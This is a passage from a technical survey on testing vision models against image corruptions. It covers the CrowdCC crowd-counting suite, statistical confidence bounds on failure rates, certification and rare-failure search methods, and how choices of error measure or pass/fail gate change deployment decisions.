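Aerial images also differ from ordinary photographs in scale. A blur 5 pixels wide barely affects a car that spans 200 pixels in a street scene, but can erase one that spans 15 pixels in an aerial image. Blur settings copied from ImageNet-C therefore make a much harder test for aerial images. Crowd images have the same problem because a distant head may cover only a few pixels.

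### Crowd counting: building the suite

*CrowdCC*, published in October 2026, is the most thoroughly documented of these suites. It tests 26 crowd-counting models on 2,432 images from four datasets. It applies 23 corruptions from six families, each at three severity levels. The last column gives the average rise in counting error, as a percentage of the error on clean images.

| Family | Corruptions | Rise in error |
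|---|---|---|
| Environment | Rain, snow, haze, hard shadows | 46% |
| Optics and motion | Camera shake, distant defocus, lens flare, dirty lens | 58% |
| Sensor and exposure | Two kinds of noise, low light, clipped highlights, dark corners | 63% |
| Encoding and transport | Video compression, moiré patterns, lost resolution, lost data | 32% |
| Scene clutter | Crowd-like textures, figures resembling people, other objects | 16% |
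| Visibility loss | Changed viewpoint, poles and railings, narrower view | 25% |

Seven of the corruptions move or hide people, so the developers corrected the head counts. Suppose an image shows 200 people, a narrower view leaves 150, and a model counts 135. Compared with the old label, the error would be 65 people, but the model missed only 15 of those it could see. The suite then divides the error by the share of people left,

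corrected error = error / (1 − share removed),

which gives 15/0.75 = 20. This makes the result comparable with the error on the full image.

The division assumes that errors grow in proportion to the crowd. This assumption makes little difference in a typical case, since the median share of people removed is 9.4%. In the most extreme setting, the narrower view removes 80.3% of the people, and the formula multiplies the error by five. The corrected count is the right target only for testing the model. A steward watching for dangerous crowding must also allow separately for the people behind the banner.

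For six corruptions, the developers scaled the severity to the typical distance between neighbouring heads. At the highest level, camera shake blurs the image over a quarter of this distance, which is about 4 pixels in the dense crowds of ShanghaiTech A and 8 in the sparser ones of ShanghaiTech B. But shaking a given camera in the same way blurs both crowds by the same number of pixels, so an operator has to convert the levels to pixels before matching them to a real mast or lens.

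### Crowd counting: checking the rain and the overlap

One of the datasets, JHU-Crowd++, includes labelled pictures of real rain and snow, which the developers used to check their synthetic weather. They chose image statistics that distinguish real bad weather from clear conditions, using contrast and colour saturation for rain, and brightness and saturation for snow. They required each statistic's value in the synthetic images to lie between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real pictures at every severity level.

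Neither MedMNIST-C nor MediMeta-C has such a check against real images. The check can catch synthetic rain that is far too dark or too colourful, but an image with no raindrops could pass if its colours were dulled by the right amount. *CrowdCC* acknowledges that its rankings may not transfer to real weather. A direct test of this would compare the models' errors on synthetic rain with their errors on the real rainy pictures.

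The developers also checked whether any corruptions were redundant. For each one, they listed the rise in error for all 104 combinations of model and dataset, then calculated the rank correlation between each pair of lists. Seven of the 253 pairs had correlations between 0.80 and 0.90, and only one, lens flare and haze, was higher, at 0.944. The developers kept both corruptions because they have different remedies.

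These correlations may overstate the overlap. Flare and haze each raise the error by more than 200% on ShanghaiTech B and by less than 40% on each of the other datasets. Two corruptions with this pattern will correlate even if they affect different models. Calculating the correlations within each dataset would remove this effect.

### Crowd counting: which corruptions do most harm

Distant defocus, which blurs the far part of the scene, raised error the most, by an average of 98.75%, but that average depends almost entirely on one dataset.

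| Corruption | ShanghaiTech A | ShanghaiTech B | UCF-QNRF | JHU-Crowd++ | Average without ShanghaiTech B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant defocus | 22% | 320% | 29% | 24% | 25% |
| Clipped highlights | 40% | 227% | 49% | 30% | 40% |
| Haze | 39% | 252% | 28% | 18% | 28% |
| Gaussian noise | 49% | 183% | 35% | 58% | 47% |
| Snow | 54% | 115% | 37% | 36% | 42% |

Without ShanghaiTech B, defocus drops from first place to eighth, and Gaussian noise comes first. The median model miscounts clean images by only about 8 people on ShanghaiTech B, compared with 63 on ShanghaiTech A, so a few more miscounted people cause a large percentage increase in error. Defocus added 39 people to the CSRNet model's average error on ShanghaiTech B and between 19 and 30 on the other three datasets. It is CSRNet's second-worst corruption on ShanghaiTech B, after haze, but the 98.75% figure does not show that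 focus is the main risk for a buyer with a different kind of scene.

The size of the crowd has a similar effect. Corruption added an average of 4.9 people to the error in the quarter of images with the fewest people, and 32.1 in the quarter with the most. Relative to the number of people present, the error rose more in the sparse scenes, by 8.7 percentage points against 4.3. An operator who has to prevent overcrowding probably cares more about the absolute error, and a shop that counts customers about the relative error.

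Four of the models also mark where each person is. Under corruption, the share of people they found fell by 0.052 on average, while the share of their marks that were correct fell by only 0.013. The models mostly missed people and seldom marked people who weren't there, and missing people is the more dangerous error for crowd safety.

The paper concludes that clean accuracy does not reliably predict accuracy on corrupted images, because on three of the four datasets the best model on clean images was not the best on corrupted ones. But choosing the model with the lowest clean error would have added little error under corruption. Its average error on corrupted images exceeded the lowest of any model by 1.9 people on both ShanghaiTech A and ShanghaiTech B, 0.2 on JHU-Crowd++, and zero on UCF-QNRF. The 1.9 people matter more on ShanghaiTech B, where the best model's error is only 12.1. On ShanghaiTech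 A, clean and corrupted errors have a correlation of 0.93 across the 26 models, or 0.83 without the two weakest.

### Crowd counting with 8-bit arithmetic

Small computers near a camera often run a compressed version of a model. Developers normally train with 32-bit numbers and may then convert them to 16 or 8 bits to save time and energy. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, so the conversion rounds the model's calculations.

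Conversion to 16 bits changed the relative degradation by a median of 0.04 percentage points. Conversion to 8 bits changed it by 1.91 points, in no consistent direction. Degradation fell in 60 of the 104 combinations of model and dataset and rose in 44, a split that chance could easily produce.

Although the median is small, the conversion can still harm some models. On ShanghaiTech B, converting the model MCNN from 32-bit to 8-bit barely changed its error on clean images (from 18.3 to 18.2 people) but raised its average error under corruption from 41.9 to 52.4, which a test on clean images alone would have missed.

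Relative degradation can also make a model look more robust when it has become less accurate. Converting ZIP-Pico to 8 bits raised its error on JHU-Crowd++ from 76.0 to 91.4 people on clean images and from 85.0 to 95.8 on corrupted ones. Its relative degradation fell from 11.9% to 4.8% only because the clean error rose more.

Converting the models to lower precision sometimes changed which one was best under corruption. On JHU-Crowd++, CCTrans-Full led with 32 bits and STEERER-HRNet with 8. Teams should run the suite on the version they will install, preferably on the same hardware. *CrowdCC* measured accuracy on a data-centre processor. It measured speed and energy on a small Jetson computer, using separately compiled versions of the models. The 8-bit versions were slower than the 16-bit ones in 17 of 104 measurements.

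### Does tailoring change the result?

*CrowdCC* tests the same models on the same images in each family, so its results can be compared across families. Sensor and exposure faults can affect almost any camera application, whereas the scene clutter was designed to confuse crowd counters. Ranking the 26 models by relative degradation in each family gives a rank correlation of −0.51, so models that withstand sensor faults well tend to degrade more under clutter. For example, MobileCount ranks last for sensor faults but fourth for clutter, while CCST ranks first for sensor faults and second to last for clutter.

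This is good evidence that application-specific tests can find different weaknesses, although clutter is a change in the scene rather than a corruption of the image. Among the true corruptions, CCST is again the clearest example, as it also ranks second to last for encoding and transport faults. Its stability makes it a reasonable choice for someone with a noisy sensor and a good cable, but not for someone with a poor radio link.

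The effect on the choice of model is smaller. Clutter raises errors by only 16% on average, and clean accuracy largely determines which model counts best under corruption. Likewise, the same model had the lowest mCE on all six suites in DeepBench's first experiment. In SegSTRONG-C, by contrast, two surgical networks that had tied on clean footage performed differently under staged bleeding.

For a team short of time, the most useful faults to add to a generic suite are those it cannot represent at all. *MSC-Bench* found the main weakness it reports by degrading two sensors together, and *CrowdCC* found CCST's main weakness by damaging the video stream. Replacing generic noise with a slightly more realistic version may also be worth the effort, but none of these suites compared the two on the same models.

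## Estimating failure rates: sampling, confidence bounds and guarantees

A plain average over a corruption suite can rank models, but it does not show how often one of them will fail at a site. For that, each condition needs a weight. The overall failure rate is

R = Σ p(c) · R(c),

where p(c) is the share of use that takes place in condition c, and R(c) is the probability of failure in that condition. The conditions must not overlap and must together cover all use. The table applies the formula to invented figures for the level crossing, where a failure is a missed person.

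| Condition | Share of use | Failure rate | Contribution to R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| Rain | 8% | 5% | 0.4% |
| Fog | 2% | 30% | 0.6% |
| Total | 100% | | 1.9% |

The unweighted mean of the three failure rates is 12%, more than six times the true figure. Fog makes up 2% of use but causes 32% of the failures, so R depends heavily on how common fog is. Each additional percentage point of fog that replaces clear weather adds 0.29 percentage points to R. R is 1.6% with 1% fog, 2.8% with 5% fog, and 4.2% with 10% fog.

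Each weather condition should be weighted by its share of the occasions when someone is on the tracks, because a detector can only miss a person who is there. Weather records instead give each condition's share of hours. If people take the footbridge in heavy rain, for example, heavy rain should get less weight than its share of the year.

Weighting also reduces the number of tests needed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026), which covers software in general, points out that a single failing input proves that failure is possible but not how often it happens. It gives the example of a fault that can occur only on inputs of 50 or more, which make up 0.57% of use. The failure rate therefore cannot exceed 0.57%, even if the program fails on all of those inputs. Random sampling from ordinary use reaches them only about once in 176 draws, so it takes far fewer tests to sample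 them directly and multiply their failure rate by their share of use. Similarly, only one in 50 random tests at the crossing would be foggy.

The best split of tests between conditions depends on the question. If n(c) is the number of tests in condition c and the shares are known, the estimate of R has the variance

Σ p(c)² · R(c) · (1 − R(c)) / n(c).

With 1,000 tests divided equally among clear, rainy and foggy conditions, the standard error of R is 0.50 percentage points. Dividing them in proportion to how often each condition occurs in use lowers it to 0.41 points, and the best split (771 clear, 150 rainy and 79 foggy tests) lowers it to 0.37. The equal split, which is common in benchmarks, therefore gives the least precise estimate of the overall rate of the three. It gives a much more precise estimate for fog alone, with a standard error of 2.5 points from 333 foggy tests, compared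 with 10 points from the 20 foggy tests in the proportional split.

### Tests without a failure

If a model fails with probability r in each independent test, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. The upper 95% confidence bound is the rate at which such a perfect record would have a probability of only 5%. Setting (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r).

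For a rate of 1%, n is 298.1, so a team needs 299 tests without failure. A handy approximation for the bound is 3/n.

These 299 tests, drawn at random from ordinary use, support a claim about R but provide little evidence about the failure rate in fog. About six of them would be foggy, and six successes give an upper bound of 39% on that rate.

Claims about many conditions at once need more tests, because each bound has its own chance of being wrong. With 20 independent 95% bounds, the chance that at least one is too low can reach 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% equally among the 20 bounds, leaving 0.25% for each. The number of failure-free tests then rises to

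ln(0.0025) / ln(0.99) = 596.1,

or 597 per condition and 11,940 in total. The correction works even if the results for different conditions are correlated. It doubles the cost here, but 100 conditions would need only 757 tests each, because the number grows with the logarithm of the number of conditions.

### Tests with some failures

A rule that allows no failures rejects many good models. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing 299 tests in a row. The Clopper-Pearson bound extends the same reasoning to tests with failures. If a model fails e times in n tests, the upper bound U is the rate at which e or fewer failures would have a probability of α:

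Σ (k = 0 to e) C(n, k) · Uᵏ · (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = α.

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tests out of n, and α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. The table shows how many tests it takes to bring U below 1%.

| Failures allowed | Tests needed | Chance of passing with a true rate of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% |

The team has to choose a row before testing. If it plans 299 tests, sees one failure and continues to 473, it gives the model two chances to pass. A model with a true failure rate of 1% would then have a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

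*SafeRestore* (Yang and Wang, 2026) applies the bound to factory inspection. Its system can sharpen or otherwise restore an electron microscope image before a defect detector examines it. The system returns an image automatically only if two rates stay below 15%: the rate at which the detector misses a defect, meaning it finds less than a quarter of the defect's pixels, and the rate at which it marks too much of the clean area. In one training run, the detector missed the defect in 14 of 158 accepted images with defects. This is an observed rate of 8.9%, with an upper bound of 13.5%, below the 15% limit. For false marks, 12 of 169 images gave an upper bound of 11.3%. Yang and Wang allowed a 10% chance of error overall and split it between the two bounds.

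They count lost defects only among images that contain a defect. Including defect-free images would have lowered the rate without improving the detector, as including empty frames would at the crossing.

The Clopper-Pearson bound also applies to the frequency of a condition. If 4 of 200 independent occasions were foggy, the estimated fog share is 2%, but its upper 95% bound is 4.5%. R could then be 2.6% instead of 1.9%, even if the failure rates were known exactly.

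### Corrupted copies and neighbouring frames

All these formulas assume independent tests. Suppose a team takes 20 photographs of people at the crossing and makes 50 corrupted copies of each. It has 1,000 test images, but a person in a bright jacket may be easy to detect in every copy and a person in dark clothing hard to detect in most of them. If any two copies of the same photograph have results with a correlation of ρ, N photographs with m copies each are worth about

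N·m / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

independent tests. With ρ = 0.6, the 1,000 images are worth 33. Making 500 copies of each photograph instead of 50 would not change this figure noticeably. A thousand different photographs with one random corruption setting each would be far more informative, although the model would process the same number of images.

Neighbouring video frames have the same problem. At 25 frames per second, 299 frames cover about 12 seconds and may all show the same person in the same place.

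Resampling whole groups can correct for this. Suppose the team tests 100 frames from each of 12 foggy nights. The detector misses the person in 18 frames on each of two nights and makes no errors on the other ten, so its failure rate is 36/1,200, or 3%. Treating the frames as independent gives an upper 95% bound of about 3.9%.

A bootstrap by night instead draws 12 nights at random from the 12, with replacement, and recalculates the failure rate. Some draws contain neither of the two nights with failures, and others contain one of them several times. After thousands of repetitions, the 95th percentile of the recalculated rates is the approximate upper bound. Here it is 6%, because all the failures come from only those two nights.

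The bootstrap is unreliable with few groups, and it can't give a useful upper bound when no failures are observed, because every resample then has a failure rate of zero. A cautious alternative is to treat each night as a single test. Twelve nights without a failure give an upper bound of 22%, and a bound below 1% would take 299 nights without a failure.

The group to resample depends on the claim. For a claim about one camera, the group might be the night or the weather event. For a claim about a product sold to many railways, it should be the site, because hundreds of nights at one crossing do not show how the detector performs at another. Yang and Wang could not group their images this way because the public dataset does not record which silicon wafer or production lot each image came from. They warn that their bounds may be too low if related images appear in different parts of the data.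 Resampling cannot supply variety that the data lack, so Hu and colleagues' overlapping subsets were a weak check of their thresholds.

### One image under many settings, or many images

Some methods guarantee performance for one image under randomly chosen corruption settings. Let q(x) be the probability that a model fails on image x when software draws the setting θ at random. The failure rate for the condition is the average of q(x) over all images:

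R(c) = average over x of q(x).

A 5% failure rate might mean that the model fails on every image under 5% of the settings, or that it fails on 5% of the images under all settings. In the second case, it would always miss certain people, and waiting for the next video frame would not help. A small q(x) for one image also gives no information about the next image.

Many methods therefore report the share of images for which q(x) is probably below some tolerance. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) criticises the result, a probability about a probability about a probability. Accuracy directly estimates a single probability. In *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) define a risk over a distribution of corruptions around each image, instead of the adversary's worst change. For the crossing, the simplest way to estimate R(c) is to draw a new image and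 a new setting for every test.

### Bounds for one image

Estimating q(x) by counting failures takes many samples when q(x) is tiny. *CC-Cert* (Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues, 2021) reduces the number needed by also using the size of the changes in a model's output. Suppose a classifier gives its top two classes probabilities of 0.70 and 0.20. Half the gap between them is d = 0.25, so the top class stays the same if every class probability changes by less than 0.25.

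Their method creates random corrupted copies and records the largest change Z in any class probability. For every positive number t,

P(Z ≥ d) ≤ E[exp(t·Z)] / exp(t·d),

where E stands for the average over all possible settings. The method estimates this average from 200 copies and picks the t that gives the lowest bound. It repeats this 30 times, keeps the highest of the 30 results and divides it by 0.9 as a safety margin.

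Pautov and colleagues tested the method on 500 pictures from CIFAR-10 with brightness changes of up to 40%. An ordinary network classified 58.4% of the pictures correctly at all 20 brightness settings on a grid. The method certified a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 for 55.2% of the pictures, and below 1 in 10 billion for 47.8%. Counting failures alone would require about 30 billion copies of a picture, with no failures, to support the stricter claim with 95% confidence, whereas this method used 6,000 copies.

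The saving depends on the assumption that the spread of exp(t·Z) is not much larger than its average. Suppose the output changes abruptly in a narrow range of settings that has a probability of 1 in 100,000. A sample of 6,000 copies would miss this range 94% of the time, and the calculated bound could then be far too low.

When pictures varied in both scale and brightness, the method certified 10.4% of them at the strictest level, but only 10.2% were correct at every grid setting. If both figures come from the same 500 pictures, at least one certified picture failed on the grid. This is a reason for caution, but it does not prove the bound wrong, because the failure may lie at an extreme setting with almost no probability.

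In the same experiments, the share of pictures classified correctly throughout depended heavily on the range of settings. The ordinary network classified 91.6% of the pictures correctly at every contrast setting, but it classified none correctly at every combination of contrast and brightness.

Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend (2022), in *PRoA*, make no assumption about how the output changes. They count the copies on which the output stays close enough to the original for the answer to be safe, and keep sampling until the result is clear. Ordinary bounds do not allow such a flexible stopping point, so they use a wider margin that holds at every sample size n simultaneously:

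ε(n) = √{ [0.6 · ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + ln(24/δ)/1.8] / n }.

Here δ is the permitted chance of error. With a tolerance of 5%, the method certifies an image once the share of safe copies minus ε(n) reaches 95%, and rejects it once that share plus ε(n) falls below 95%.

This flexibility requires many more copies for images with few failures. At 99.99% confidence, an image without any failures needs about 3,800 copies, compared with 180 in a zero-failure test of fixed size. Clearly unstable images need fewer because the method can reject them early.

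Zhang and colleagues rotated 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures by up to 35 degrees. An ordinary network had an accuracy of 76.8% under random rotations, so its average failure rate was 23.2%. The method certified 32.0% of the pictures as failing under at most 5% of rotations, and 26.9% withstood a search over a grid of angles. Neither of these two percentages gives the average failure rate. If only the certified percentage were known, the average failure rate could be as high as 70%.

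More recent work still faces a trade-off between safety and usefulness. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) uses the gap between the scores of a model's leading classes to calculate upper bounds on how often a corruption changes the model's answer. The observed rate never exceeded the bound in 5,040 groups of results, but the bounds were about four to five times the observed rates. A stricter certificate based on clean images covered less than 1% of corrupted CIFAR-10 images, though none of those it covered changed class.

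### Searching for rare failures

Another approach steers the sampling towards failures. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, give every input a score that rises as the network gets closer to an error and reaches zero when the error occurs. Their method, multi-level splitting, works as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 random inputs and find the score that the worst 1,000 reach.
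2. Copy these 1,000 until there are 10,000 again, and alter the copies at random. Reject any alteration that takes the score back below that level.
3. Repeat with the worst tenth of the new inputs until the score reaches zero.

Each round reaches a region about a tenth as probable as the previous one, so six full rounds correspond to a failure probability of one in a million. In general, the estimate is the product of the shares kept in each round.

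Webb and colleagues tried splitting on a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Formal proofs had shown that 172 of 500 safety properties could fail. Splitting found a failure for all 172, typically within about three seconds per property. Plain sampling took about three minutes and missed eight, even with 10 billion samples per property.

*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) turns a related method into a pass-or-fail test that limits the chance of wrongly passing a network. The test keeps a few samples, sometimes only two, and repeatedly replaces the one furthest from failure with a new one that is closer. The network passes if it survives a set number of replacements.

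With two samples and a 1% chance of wrongly passing, a test for a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰ needs at most 64 replacements, or about 3,200 runs of the network at about 50 runs per replacement. A probability of 10⁻³⁰ needs 167 replacements, or about 8,350 runs. The number of runs therefore grows with the logarithm of 1/probability, whereas in plain sampling it grows in proportion to 1/probability. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (2023) also uses the network's gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect the output.

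These methods can go wrong if a failure lies in an isolated region that small alterations rarely reach. The limit in Tit and colleagues' test is exact only if every new sample is independent of the old ones, which the method achieves only approximately. These methods are most useful for finding failures that plain sampling would miss. A failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰ for one photograph makes no practical difference to R if the detector misses one in a hundred of the other people.

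### Proving that no setting fails

Formal verification checks every setting in a range, including those that sampling would miss. *DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021) applies it to haze, using the standard fog formula with the same transmission, t = 1 − ε, for every pixel. The image is clear at ε = 0 and a solid colour at ε = 1. A search by testing tries ε = 0.5, then 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the result, and so on until it has located an error to within 0.002. It could miss an error at 0.3 if the network is right again at 0.5. The formal version translates the network and the haze formula into mathematical constraints. A solver then either finds an error between 0 and the chosen ε or proves that there is none.

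Paterson and colleagues compared the two versions on 30 images of speed limit signs with two small networks. Both versions found the same thresholds for each image, so the search that needed less computation missed nothing in this test. The networks were simple, with clean accuracies of 81.6% and 84.7%, and the images measured only 32 by 32 pixels. Formal methods are hard to scale to the much larger networks in current use.

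Resistance to arbitrary small pixel changes did not predict resistance to haze. On one sign, both networks had the same threshold for pixel changes, but one withstood haze up to 0.451 and the other only up to 0.225.

A proof can also help bound a failure rate. If a network is provably correct on an image x for all haze up to 0.451, and haze exceeds that level in 3% of hazy conditions, then q(x) is at most 3%. The proof removes the sampling error for this image, but the 3% still has to come from measurements at the site. The haze formula also ignores distance, so the proof may not hold for real haze.

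### Choosing the model on the test data

A confidence bound applies to a model that the team fixed before seeing the test results. Yang and Wang trained their system five times from different random starting points, and one version passed. Each test had at most a 10% chance of passing a version that exceeded a limit, but if the factory installed whichever version passed, the chance of a wrong approval could be as high as 5 × 10% = 50%. Yang and Wang therefore did not select the passing version for use.

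The same applies to a team that tests 40 detectors and buys one with no failures in 299 tests. If every detector fails 1% of the time and the results are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one passes all 299 tests. The team can choose a detector on one set of images and test only that one on new images. It can also apply a Bonferroni correction for all 40, which raises the required number of failure-free tests from 299 to 666. All 40 detectors can use the same 666 images.

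Changing a threshold, a training method or the list of accepted corruptions after seeing the results has the same effect as choosing between models.

### Choosing images that react to corruption

Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, built the test set BENCH-C to reveal differences between models. They started with 4,000 multiple-choice questions about images and applied 19 corruptions at five severity levels. They kept 1,750 questions on which each of three small models changed its answer between severity levels, then selected 849 that scored highly for both answer changes and variety of content.

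Selecting questions this way makes the test more sensitive but unsuitable for estimating a failure rate. Across 13 models, corruption turned 23% of the originally correct answers to the selected questions into wrong ones. If the rate were 3% for the questions left out, it would be about 7% for all 4,000. The selection can also bias the rate downward, because it removes questions on which a model gives the same wrong answer at every severity level. It also made driving-related questions less common. Sui and colleagues state that the test set does not estimate how common failures are in natural use.

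Testing more images selected for their difficulty makes the estimated failure rate more precise but does not remove its bias. Weighting can correct for oversampling difficult images if every image had some chance of selection and the team knows those chances. A team can keep a set of difficult images for finding faults and draw a separate random sample to estimate the failure rate.

### The simulated distribution

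Every confidence bound calculated from synthetic corruptions holds only for the simulated distribution. It accounts for the chance that the team drew an unusually easy sample from its simulator, but not for errors in the fog formula, the range of settings or the assumed frequency of each setting. For example, a detector might pass a million tests in simulated uniform fog and still fail when real fog glows around a lamp.

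Even real test images support a bound only for the population they came from. Yang and Wang applied their system to defects whose shapes they had kept out of training and certification. Only three of the five trained versions, including the one that had passed, accepted any images. These versions lost the defect in 81.1% to 90.3% of the images they accepted, although the limit was 15%. The bound was mathematically correct, but the new defects were outside the population it covered.

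A modest number of real images can correct a failure rate estimated from a simulator. Suppose the detector misses people in 30% of 10,000 independent synthetic foggy images. The crossing's team also photographs 200 independent staged scenes, each in real fog and again on a clear day, and adds synthetic fog of the same density to the clear images. The detector fails only in the real fog in 14 scenes and only in the synthetic fog in 4. The failure rate is therefore about (14 − 4)/200, or 5 points, higher in real fog, and the corrected estimate is 35%.

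This estimate has a standard error of 2.1 points, compared with 3.4 for the 200 real images alone. The gain depends on how often the real and synthetic results agree. If they disagree in most scenes, the synthetic images add nothing, and the team should rely on the real ones.

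## From test results to a decision: error measures, thresholds and standards

A corruption test can produce hundreds of error rates, which an operator must use to decide whether to install the model, restrict its use or reject it. This requires a measure that summarizes the error rates and a threshold that the result must meet, and changing either can reverse the decision.

Suppose fog raises the error rate of crossing detector A from 2% to 8%, and that of detector B from 10% to 15%.

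| Measure | Detector A | Detector B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in clear air | 2% | 10% | A |
| Error in fog | 8% | 15% | A |
| Rise in error | 6 points | 5 points | B |
| Relative degradation | 300% | 50% | B |
| Accuracy in fog as a share of clear accuracy | 93.9% | 94.4% | B |

Detector A misses fewer people in both conditions, so it is the better choice, yet B scores better on all three measures of loss. Relative degradation exaggerates the difference most because it divides by the clean error. If A's developers halved its clean error to 1% and its error in fog stayed at 8%, its relative degradation would rise from 300% to 700%, even though the detector had improved.

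### Five measures and the questions they answer

The next table compares three more invented detectors by the share of people they miss. mCE divides each error by that of a baseline model, which here misses 20% of people in rain and 50% in fog. The failure rate in use weights clear weather, rain and fog at 90%, 8% and 2%, as in the earlier example.

| | Detector C | Detector D | Detector E |
|---|---|---|---|
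| Error in clear weather | 2% | 4% | 12% |
| Error in rain | 4% | 10% | 14% |
| Error in fog | 30% | 20% | 22% |
| mCE | 40 | 45 | 57 |
| Relative degradation, rain and fog | 750% | 275% | 50% |
| Error in the worst condition | 30% | 20% | 22% |
| Failure rate in use | 2.7% | 4.8% | 12.4% |
| Error for people lying on the track | 40% | 15% | 25% |

mCE answers which model copes best with a set of corruptions when some are harder than others. Its weights come from the baseline. Here, an extra percentage point of error in rain raises the score 2.5 times as much as an extra point in fog, because the baseline makes fewer errors in rain. With a baseline that missed only 25% of people in fog, C would score 70 and D 65, so D would take the lead without any change to either detector.

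Relative degradation measures how much corruption worsens a model's performance compared with its own clean performance, which helps a developer decide what to work on. Weather has little effect on Detector E, but the detector misses 12% of people on a clear day, so its developer should first improve its accuracy in clear weather.

The worst-condition score shows whether the model becomes unusable in any tested condition. It depends on which conditions the team tested, and chance makes the model look worse than it is. If a detector's true miss rate for people is 10% in each of 20 conditions and the team runs 100 tests per condition, the worst observed rate will typically be about 16%. The team should retest the worst condition on new images before rejecting a model.

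The failure rate in use measures how often the model will fail at the site, which is closest to what the operator wants to know. Detector C has the lowest rate, but it misses two in five people lying on the track, who may be unable to get out of the way. This weakness is visible only in a separate error rate for each hazard class, and the test set needs enough pictures of people lying down to measure that rate.

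### Driver monitoring: a gate that no network passed

A weighted score allows strengths such as speed to offset a dangerous weakness, whereas a gate is a minimum requirement that must be met regardless of other strengths. *Beyond aggregate scores* (Florez-Zela, 2026) applies gates to six small networks that classify a driver's eyes as open or closed. A driver-monitoring system can combine these classifications over time to estimate drowsiness.

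Florez-Zela trained the six networks on infrared eye pictures of 26 people and tested them on 9,377 pictures of five others. Their accuracy on clean pictures ranged from 97.9% to 99.0%. The table shows how four of them performed under the mildest Gaussian noise, which had a standard deviation of 10 brightness steps.

| Network | Closed eyes called open, clean | Open eyes called closed, clean | Closed eyes called open, noise | Open eyes called closed, noise |
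|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 1.1% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 4.6% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.7% | 8.7% | 81.2% | 18.6% |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 0.5% | 3.9% | 0% | 100% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 0.6% | 11.1% | 0% | 100% |

In a car, EfficientNet-B0 would miss most closed eyes, which could leave a sleeping driver without a warning. MobileNetV3-Large and ShuffleNetV2 would classify every driver as asleep, and drivers would soon ignore or disable the alarm. Ordinary accuracy does not reveal this second failure, because 86% of the test pictures show closed eyes.

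Changes in brightness and blur reduced performance much less than noise did. Florez-Zela had varied brightness and contrast during training but had not added noise, so the good results for brightness are weak evidence of robustness to unfamiliar conditions.

The gates used a different dataset, RT-BENE, which contains video frames of both eyes in natural surroundings. Florez-Zela trained new copies of the networks on it and tested them on 77,119 frames of 11 people who were absent from the tested copy's training data. The 21 corrupted conditions covered only nine distinct settings: three brightness changes, three strengths of motion blur and three strengths of noise, with five random patterns for each strength of noise.

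To pass, a network had to meet three requirements:

- In every corrupted condition, it had to recognise at least 50% of the open frames and 50% of the blinks.
- It could not give the same answer for 95% or more of the frames in any corrupted condition.
- On a Jetson Nano, a small computer suited to vehicles, it had to process 95% of eye pairs within 33.3 milliseconds each.

| Network | Time per pair, 95th percentile | Lowest recognition rate for either class | Conditions with one dominant answer |
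|---|---|---|---|
| ShuffleNetV2 | 12.7 ms | 0% | 10 |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 23.6 ms | 18.2% | 0 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 46.9 ms | 16.2% | 0 |
| EfficientFormer-L1 | 50.9 ms | 0.6% | 5 |
| DeiT-Tiny | 52.7 ms | 30.5% | 0 |
| RepViT-M1.0 | 64.1 ms | 0% | 15 |

No network passed, and Florez-Zela kept the thresholds rather than selecting the best of the failing networks. The 50% requirement is lenient, since guessing by coin toss would correctly classify about half of each class. Florez-Zela describes it as a screen for comparing models, not a limit for certifying cars.

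The rule against a dominant answer would fail even a perfect network, because about 96% of the RT-BENE frames show open eyes and the network would correctly answer "open" for all of them. This did not affect the outcome, because every network also missed the 50% requirement. Still, a team should check its gates on a hypothetical perfect model before using them.

An older weighted score from the same project would have led to a different decision. It combines accuracy, explanation quality, efficiency and robustness for four of the networks. ShuffleNetV2 came first under all three standard weightings and under 75% of all possible ones, although noise can make it completely fail to recognise one class.

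Further training can also reduce one type of error while increasing the other. On clean RT-BENE frames, ShuffleNetV2 trained on that dataset mistook open eyes for blinks 70 percentage points less often than the version trained on infrared pictures, but it missed blinks 11 points more often. The average score improved greatly despite the increase in missed blinks, which could leave a closed eye undetected.

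The study has few participants, and Florez-Zela trained each network only once per data split. A blink lasts a fraction of a second, so missing one is not the same as missing a driver who has fallen asleep. The results are better evidence for separating the two kinds of error than for the ranking of these six networks.

### Changes in image features and changes in the verdict

Some robustness tests measure how far a corruption moves an image's embedding (the list of numbers that represents the image in the network) instead of counting errors. *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection* (Richards, 2026) compared this movement with the change in a decision.

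Richards gave the image-text model CLIP six hazardous descriptions, such as "a cyclist in the lane", and five harmless ones, such as "a clear lane ahead". If f(x) is the embedding of image x and g(t) that of description t, the hazard margin is

Λ(x) = max over hazardous h of f(x)·g(h) − max over harmless n of f(x)·g(n).

A positive margin means "hazard". For an image x and its corrupted version x′, the embedding drift is ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ and the margin drift is |Λ(x) − Λ(x′)|.

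The two can differ because only movement in certain directions affects the margin. With one description of each kind, the margin depends only on the position of f(x) along the direction g(h) − g(n). A corruption can therefore move the embedding a long way at right angles to this direction without changing the margin, but even a short movement along it can reverse the verdict if the margin was close to zero.

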